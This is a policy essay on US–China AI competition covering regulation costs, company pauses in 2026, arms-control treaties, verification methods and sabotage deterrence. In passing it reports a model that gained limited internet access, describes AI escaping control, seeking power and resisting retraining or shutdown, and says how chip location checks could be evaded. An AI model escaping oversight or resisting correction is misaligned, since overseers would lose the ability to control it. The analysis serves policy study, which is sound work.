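ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to estimate how an American slowdown would affect China's progress. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, but part of China's progress comes from following closely. Its developers train on American models' answers, buy specialised training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, and copy methods that others have shown to work. The Institute for Progress estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a 13-month lead, and that training on American models' answers closes about half of that lead.

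Going from two to sixteen takes three doublings, so on this estimate each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months. The table applies the estimate to a country that limits its developers' compute. It assumes that the relationship stays the same and that copying always recovers half of the lead.

| Share of their compute that American developers keep | Lead from compute alone | Lead after copying |
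|---|---|---|
| All | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| A sixteenth | None | None |

The calculation is crude, and a doubling of Chinese compute would shrink the American lead as much as a halving of American compute. But its result is consistent with ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits on compute would use up much of the lead but not all of it. A rule that only delayed the release of new models might shrink the lead even less, because Chinese developers would also have to wait for those models before they could copy them. American developers are also trying to prevent copying directly. Anthropic says its early measures cut the data that copiers could collect by 90–99%, though it expects copiers to find ways around these measures.

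People who want the US to widen its lead before slowing down seldom say how big a lead they want. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. They also worried about China's other advantages, such as its electricity and engineering graduates, but she argues that none of these would matter much during a slowdown while China is short of advanced chips. As for talent, 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. If no measured lead is ever enough, "get ahead first" can be used to argue against any limit at any time. Someone who makes the argument in good faith should be able to say how many months of lead would be enough.

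### Mutually assured deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) attacks the broader belief that safety rules make a country lose the AI race. He calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". He argues that it makes sense only if the rules were slowing developers down enough to matter, dropping them produces a lasting lead, and the country that gets ahead this way ends up safer.

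His evidence for the first point is how fast American leads have shrunk. On a ranking of user preferences, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. These figures are strong evidence that rivals can reach a given level soon after the leader does, but weaker evidence that leads disappear, because the gap on a test has to shrink as everyone approaches full marks. The gap on the user ranking had widened slightly by March 2026, and the lead measured in months has been fairly steady. Even a short lead could be valuable if research is accelerating so fast that seven months is a whole generation of AI.

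His evidence that rules cost little is the weakest part of the article.

- IBM reported that new data standards cut the time it needed to clear data for use by about 60%. This is a company's account of its own internal programme, and nobody was delaying a frontier model.
- He cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main thing that would help the market grow. The market in question was digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies.
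- Median review times for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. That is good evidence that a well-run regulator is faster than a badly run one. It also means that careful review still takes the better part of a year, which is longer than the American lead in AI.

Abiri's case is stronger on China. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it, so Chinese companies do face rules, contrary to what American lobbyists sometimes suggest. But six months is also a serious delay, which counts against his own claim. He adds that most leading Chinese models later passed the assessment in weeks, once officials had standardised the paperwork. How a government writes a rule and staffs its enforcement seems to matter more than whether the rule exists, and Abiri concludes something similar.

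His third point covers three periods. Over the next year or so, he sees hacking and disinformation as the main dangers, and he shows that the usual remedies for disinformation depend on law. Labels that record where a video came from work only if platforms have to keep them, and platforms have little reason to explain their ranking systems unless someone makes them. Over one to three years, he worries that AI will help more people make biological weapons, and that governments without testing rules won't notice the danger in advance. Beyond that, he argues that nobody could recall an AGI that escaped control, so a country that skipped precautions to win the race would gain very little.

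The first of these is the most convincing, because the harm has already begun. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved the stock market. The second depends mostly on forecasts, including Amodei's from 2023. The third is a reason for whoever comes first to be cautious, but it doesn't address the worry that the other side will come first and be reckless. Abiri replies that models spread anyway, so a reckless government could obtain the careful country's AI. He mistakenly gives a leak of Llama 3's weights as one example. Meta published that model openly, and the weights that leaked in 2023 were those of the original LLaMA.

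The article is therefore a good answer to a senator who says testing requirements will lose the race to China. It answers AEI much less completely, because Abiri defends oversight in general and never shows that a country could stop for a year and keep its position.

### What governments and companies did in 2026

The US government's record doesn't match what either side claims. President Trump's June order ruled out compulsory licences, but in the same month export controls took Anthropic's two best models off the market, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials who thought rules would make the US lose the race were willing to restrict leading American models once they saw a specific security problem. However, they restricted only who could use the models, so Anthropic was still free to train its next one.

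Congress has also been reluctant to remove rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which supporters of the ban said was needed to avoid losing to China. Seventeen Republican governors objected, and the Senate removed the ban almost unanimously. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) describes how the idea returned that November in Congress and in a leaked draft from the administration.

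The European Union did loosen its rules. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties cover uses such as hiring and medical devices. Delaying them saves European companies paperwork but does not bring a European frontier model any closer. The amendment also tightened the rules in one area by banning apps that create fake nude images.

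A middle power has no frontier lead to lose, so the objection to regulating AI there has to be that it would lose investment or get foreign products late. Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who accepts that Europe's digital rules cost small firms money but blames its technology gap mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and restrictive immigration. If she is right, postponing the AI Act will not close that gap. A country that barely uses AI risks even less by regulating it, and would probably have more trouble finding people to enforce the rules.

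OpenAI carried out the clearest tests of a unilateral pause. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador* reports that OpenAI also asked about a quarter of its production engineers to focus on security, and that Anthropic put off the main training of its next model until at least January and moved more than 100 employees to safety work.

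No public evidence shows that a Chinese company gained from either of OpenAI's pauses. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was fairly close to the frontier when its weights came out in November. But it was measured against an Anthropic model, so a pause at OpenAI can't explain the size of the gap, and Moonshot must have done much of the training before the second pause ended. OpenAI announced more powerful models within months, as Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* notes with some scepticism.

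Altman says that slowing down significantly hurt his company's competitive position. Other American companies probably benefited most, since they had the chips to use the time, though none has reported a gain. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, at most an eighth of a seven-month lead, and the first affected only part of the company's training. They show that a leading developer can stop for a couple of weeks and recover, but they are little evidence of what would happen if a pause lasted a year or bound every American company.

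### Which rules slow development?

People argue about "regulation" as though every rule had the same effect on a country's speed. Some rules could even protect a lead.

| Rule | What it delays | What a foreign rival might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights and research secrets | Daily work, slightly | Less than before, because theft is harder |
| Reporting serious incidents | Very little | Some knowledge of what went wrong, if the reports are public |
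| Testing before public release | Sales, by weeks or months | Some customers, but it waits longer for models to copy |
| Approval before training or internal use | The next model | Time to catch up |
| A speed limit on AI that improves AI | Every later model | More time, especially if research would otherwise accelerate |
| A ban on superintelligence | The most advanced systems, for as long as it lasts | The chance to build them first |

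The measures in the first few rows have surprisingly wide support. ITIF opposes any ban, but its *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) supports monitoring incidents and auditing high-risk systems. Gong wants incident reporting in China. Anyone worried about Chinese espionage should welcome stricter security at American laboratories, even if engineers find it a nuisance. The objection that "they win" hardly applies to these rules, and a politician who raises it needs some evidence that the rules cause delay.

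Amodei's second essay, published at the end of November, proposes measures further down the table. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) lists several of the essay's principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block either step if the danger was unacceptable. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human help. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with each higher level allowed only after proof that safeguards are adequate. They did not mention legislation, according to Punto Informatico, but argued that no company should have to accept a competitive disadvantage alone.

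These later rules have the strongest safety case and also face the strongest competitive objection. Testing a finished model before release does little good if the danger arises inside the company while the model is helping to build the next one. But a country that limits this stage may give up the fastest progress it would ever make. Amodei puts the American lead at six to twelve months and wants to use some of it for safety. If Chinese developers keep going, the United States can use that time only once, and a second dangerous step might soon follow the first.

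## Could rivals agree to stop, and could other countries press them to?

A slowdown could last much longer than the American lead if China slowed down too. Katzke and Futerman argue that even people who want the United States to race should prefer an agreement that both countries slow down. They accept and reason from the two assumptions behind the case for racing, which are that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

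One consequence is a risk of war. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China would have reason to attack an American project before it was finished, perhaps with a limited strike that it hoped would not lead to all-out war. The United States could avoid an attack only if China hadn't noticed what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if China expected to win the race. But if China hadn't noticed, the United States would have nobody to race against. A project of that size would use too many chips and too much electricity to hide, and a race close enough for China to expect to win would leave no time to make the technology safe. Good Chinese spying might make China less inclined to attack, but it would also erase the American lead.

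The same assumptions make loss of control more likely. A system would have to improve very suddenly to overpower every army and every rival AI, and that is when methods of controlling AI are least likely to keep working. Even if the system stayed under control, a secret crash programme would leave courts and voters little time to stop the people in charge from seizing power.

This is a strong reply to the extreme version of the case for racing, but it doesn't apply to a government that only wants faster growth and better weapons. The step about China not noticing is also weaker than it looks. Even if its rival hasn't noticed, a government might race because it expects the rival to notice in two years, or because it wants the advantage for itself.

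Rendall and colleagues also warn of war and loss of control, and they add a third danger, that the United States could lose, which rarely comes up in American speeches about winning. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that China would attack, because politicians tend to treat superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to bomb a nuclear power over data centres that look harmless. They worry more about misjudgement. If hackers secretly disabled part of one side's forces, both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win.

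On loss of control, 40% of AI researchers in a 2023 survey put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or higher. Those estimates don't measure the chance of a catastrophe, because a power-seeking system might be too weak to cause one, or its developers might catch it in time.

These arguments pose a problem for anyone who wants a treaty, because leaders who take superintelligence seriously enough to sign one may also be willing to start a war to prevent it. Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction won't do either.

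### What would an agreement limit?

Proposals include a worldwide moratorium on frontier development, an international agency to regulate it, and a single international project with a monopoly on the most advanced research. The monopoly is the oldest of these ideas. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States would have handed its atomic technology to an international body. According to one explanation Hatz reports, the plan failed because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

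Like the Baruch Plan, a freeze on the number of AI chips would preserve an American lead, because American developers have far more compute than Chinese ones. A ceiling on the size of any one training run would be fairer, since both countries would face the same limit. But the United States would still have far more chips for experiments, so China would probably want something in return, such as looser export controls.

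苏 and 贾 (2025), two Shanghai scholars, warn in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* against copying nuclear control too closely. They argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in how it works and how it affects security, and that people who think in Cold War terms overlook everyone except the two leading powers. An agreement would indeed have to bind companies, and before long cover data centres in the Gulf and Europe too.

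A ceiling on the size of training runs is attractive because the largest runs are hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice during training. A run of 10^27 operations, ten times the Californian threshold for frontier models, would take about 290,000 of these chips 100 days. They would draw around 400 megawatts, as much as 300,000 American homes. A hidden site with 3,000 chips would need 26 years to finish the same run.

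That advantage shrinks as algorithms improve. If they become three times more efficient every year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, developers could train an equally capable model with about 11,000 chips after three years and 1,200 after five. Rendall and colleagues accept that widely available hardware will eventually be enough to build superintelligence. Governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling, and each reduction would affect more ordinary users. A moratorium might therefore last for years, but probably not permanently. It would last longer if it also slowed research on algorithms, which requires large experiments.

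A ceiling on training runs also does not cover progress that developers make by running many copies of existing models, for example as automated researchers. Negotiators could limit the use of AI to build its own successors, but inspectors would then have to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

### How could each side check?

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it endangers the country being monitored. Katzke and Futerman apply this to AI. Inspection is easiest when military and civilian versions of a technology look different, and when the technology isn't built into the rest of the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres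 and no economy would depend on it yet.

This argument, made in 2024, is less convincing now. The companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell AI to banks and hospitals, and their next commercial model could be the one a treaty forbids. An inspector would have to predict a model's capabilities while the company was still training it.

| Method | What it could show | How ready it is |
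|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures and electricity use | Where the large data centres are | In use |
| Customs records and chip makers' sales | Roughly how many chips a country has | In use, but smuggling distorts the totals |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects | Possible now, if governments protect them |
| Inspectors on site | Whether a country declared its chips correctly | Routine at nuclear plants, but no treaty provides for it at AI data centres |
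| Chips that report their location | Whether someone has moved them | Early versions exist |
| Training records that inspectors can re-run | Whether a developer trained what it declared | Research |
| Chips or cables that restrict large training runs | Whether a data centre can break the ceiling at all | Research |

The methods already in use can find buildings but can't reliably count chips, so the two countries would have to declare their chips and let inspectors in.

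Location checks rely on the speed of light. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. The check fails if the owner can extract the chip's secret key and use it to answer from another machine. This is a serious weakness when the owner is a government with good laboratories.

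To check training records, an inspector would ask the developer to save regular snapshots of the model and the data used between them. The inspector would then repeat some of the stretches of training between snapshots, chosen at random. If the developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, an inspector who repeated 60 would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one falsified stretch. This check can't reveal a second training run on undeclared chips. It would also require the developer to share its weights and data with a machine that both sides trusted, and nobody has built one that both sides' intelligence services would accept.

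Verification doesn't need to be perfect, though. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A country then does better by holding back if the chance that its rival complies is above 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to exceed 50%. The example assumes that a country gains very little by racing alone. A government that valued racing alone at 12 would want to cheat even if it were certain its rival was complying, so the treaty would also need a credible punishment for cheating.

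### Threatening sabotage instead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a punishment that needs no treaty. The paper calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If each state can disable the other's AI infrastructure, neither can expect to complete a bid for dominance. An attacker could begin with hacking and resort to missiles only if that failed.

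Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. MAIM might deter even those officials, because they would expect a rival to attack their AI project before they finished it.

The attacker first has to notice the project in time. A training run for superintelligence might look like work on the next chatbot, whereas a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A state could wait for proof rather than attack ordinary companies over every large training run, but it might then have only weeks to act during an intelligence explosion.

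Critics also doubt that sabotage would work. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether hacking could stop a rival's programme. A company can keep copies of a model's weights in several places and rebuild a damaged data centre. In the Cold War, an attacker risked losing its cities, but under MAIM a state that races and gets caught mainly loses money and time. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of escaping sabotage, it may decide to race.

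More forceful sabotage would be more likely to work but also more likely to start a war. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and either would find it hard to ignore a missile strike on its territory. Rendall and colleagues think leaders who could see an intelligence explosion under way in the other country might still risk war, as President Kennedy did over Cuba in 1962.

MAIM is therefore a poor replacement for an agreement, though it could support one. The threat of sabotage would give each side another reason not to cheat. Inspections would make an attack based on a false alarm less likely, because without them the most nervous government would decide what counted as a bid for dominance.

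### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but not about limiting its development. In 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 President Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would also set up a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

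The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders created a Super Intelligence Dialogue in Washington that September and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The name is misleading, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed the plans, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. The next day, Trump said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). China's record of the meeting adds little detail.

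Trump has otherwise opposed limits. Before the September summit he said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Weeks earlier he had asked American companies not to slow down, so he may not have meant a freeze. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports that he had dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "hoax". In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good", though he said it had "some bad elements". He also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" and, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*, said the United States would not let it happen.

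Chinese officials describe the danger in much stronger terms. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, 青原 (2026) warned in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. 青原 added that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Others read the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

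China's internet regulator wrote in a September 2024 safety framework that it could not rule out future AI copying itself and seeking power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A year later, the regulator added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence.

However, 青原 doesn't ask anyone to slow down in the Qiushi essay. 青原 blames unilateral export controls and exclusive groups of countries for the loss of trust, and argues that this has held up work on military AI and joint risk assessment. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a follow-up on the journal's website, 求是网, recommends firm safety limits, human control, and starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

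Chips are probably the main obstacle to going further. The United States relies on export controls because it doesn't trust China, and China sees those controls as a reason to distrust the United States. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the restrictions on advanced chips would continue, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that discussing chips in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. That could help the talks begin, but a treaty limiting compute would eventually have to deal with chips.

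Meanwhile, the incident channel could still be useful. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and broke into an American power company, American officials might take it for a Chinese attack. A quick, honest call over the channel could prevent retaliation.

The two countries could also share safety research without agreeing on limits. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think methods for controlling AI could spread in the same way, because no state wants its rival to lose control. Hatz cites work by Ding showing that sharing complex safety technology takes close cooperation and much trust, since each side may expose secrets. A method for testing models would be easier to share than one that required access to the other side's training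 code.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Both governments' behaviour suggests that China wants to lead in AI, but not that its government is rushing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are missing. Chinese state media mostly boast about how widely AI is used. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) highlights more than 600 million users of generative AI, adoption by over 30% of larger manufacturers, and progress towards making its own chips. This shows what the government wants credit for, although an official newspaper wouldn't reveal a secret programme.

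Chinese companies also still publish the weights of some of their best models, which a country trying to keep a decisive lead to itself would be unlikely to do. But publishing helps companies that are behind, because free models win users and put pressure on American prices, so Chinese companies might stop if they caught up.

The companies' own ambitions are harder to dismiss. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chinese companies seem to him to take AGI seriously as a goal now, but not yet superintelligence. That distinction may not matter much if a company succeeds in automating its own research, because this could lead to an intelligence explosion even if the company was only aiming for AGI.

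Most likely, the Chinese state isn't racing to superintelligence, but some Chinese companies are working on what a race would require. If Beijing started pooling the country's scarce compute or stopped its leading developers from publishing models, that would be much better evidence of a race than anything now public.

### What could middle powers demand?

An essay from Forethought discusses how countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea could avoid American domination if American companies build superintelligence. It assumes an extreme outcome in which the United States might produce 99% of the world's output. The essay argues that the United States needs allies to beat China, and it advises these countries to use that leverage early, because it will shrink as the American lead grows.

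Forethought proposes that these countries secure access to frontier AI, and demand a pause if the United States looks set to dominate everyone. It thinks the United States might refuse, because pausing would be a large sacrifice if the risk of losing control of AI seemed low. It therefore says the allies should also demand that American superintelligence be built to refuse any order to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty.

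Forethought thinks that to make such demands credible, the allies need to be willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if the United States denies the allies AI, though it admits this is far outside current politics. The threat might help them keep access to American AI, but it is a bad way to get a pause. If they carried it out, China would have more compute and the race would be closer, and Hatz's review includes research that finds closely matched rivals especially dangerous.

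The suppliers could slow both leaders only by refusing to sell to both. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did this together, the world's supply of new AI chips would fall drastically. Development would slow but not stop, because installed chips would keep running and algorithms would keep improving. The four countries would probably try this only if they feared superintelligence more than losing American military support.

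Forethought also suggests that, at a much later stage, allies could demand kill switches on American data centres, so that they could destroy the data centres if the United States broke its promise of access. This would be a form of MAIM for smaller countries, with the advantage that the United States would have agreed to the vulnerability. But a hostile state might hack the switches, and an American president seems very unlikely to accept them without a severe fright first.

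The guarantee of sovereignty would be binding only if no future government could retrain the AI, replace it or switch it off. The United States would therefore give up more than conquests it may not want. Americans would have to hand political and military power to a machine permanently, which Forethought concedes might seem insane to them. Other countries would also struggle to verify the guarantee, because they would have to know who would win a conflict between the AI and the people trying to overrule it.

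More modestly, allies could ask now to see the rules that govern AI in the American government, and ask for military AI that complies with international law. A later president could change those rules, but other countries would at least notice the change.

Middle powers could also form a treaty bloc. Its members could promise not to build superintelligence, open their data centres to inspection, and limit the chips and equipment they sell to non-members. Hatz describes a similar plan called "Chips for Peace", whose members would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and withhold essential inputs from other countries. Such clubs can deepen the divide between rich and poor countries. A bloc without the United States and China would also mostly prohibit activities its members did not intend to pursue.

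Smaller countries could still prepare an agreement for the leading powers to adopt when they want one, but two past cases give little reason to think smaller countries can make them want it. Ireland began campaigning at the United Nations for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the superpowers negotiated one a decade later, when it suited them. Canada led the campaign for the 1997 treaty banning landmines, which the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

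A country with hardly any AI has even less leverage. Even if it exports minerals, buyers can usually stockpile them or find another source. But its vote in the UN General Assembly counts as much as Japan's, and many such countries together could make it embarrassing for both leaders to reject talks.

### Does gaining leverage feed the race?

How a country's investment affects the race depends on what it invests in. Hosting American data centres gives it bargaining power, but also gives the leader more compute. New memory-chip factories do the same. A national frontier project would add another developer that might cut corners, and even ordinary adoption of AI brings revenue to the companies that are racing. Forethought acknowledges that just making middle powers aware of superintelligence could bring it sooner.

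Investment in verification has much less of this effect. In 1976, eight years after giving up its own nuclear weapons program, Sweden took the lead in setting up an international group of scientists to work out how to detect underground nuclear tests. When governments negotiated a complete test ban in the 1990s, much of the technical work had already been done.

A middle power could do the same for AI by funding research on tamper-resistant chips and on checking training records by re-running them, then testing inspections in its own data centres. The United States and China might accept its inspectors more readily than each other's. The middle power would need help from chip designers, most of them American, who have little commercial reason to let foreigners look inside their products. The work would cost far less than a frontier model, and even a country with hardly any AI could take part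 by training a few inspectors.
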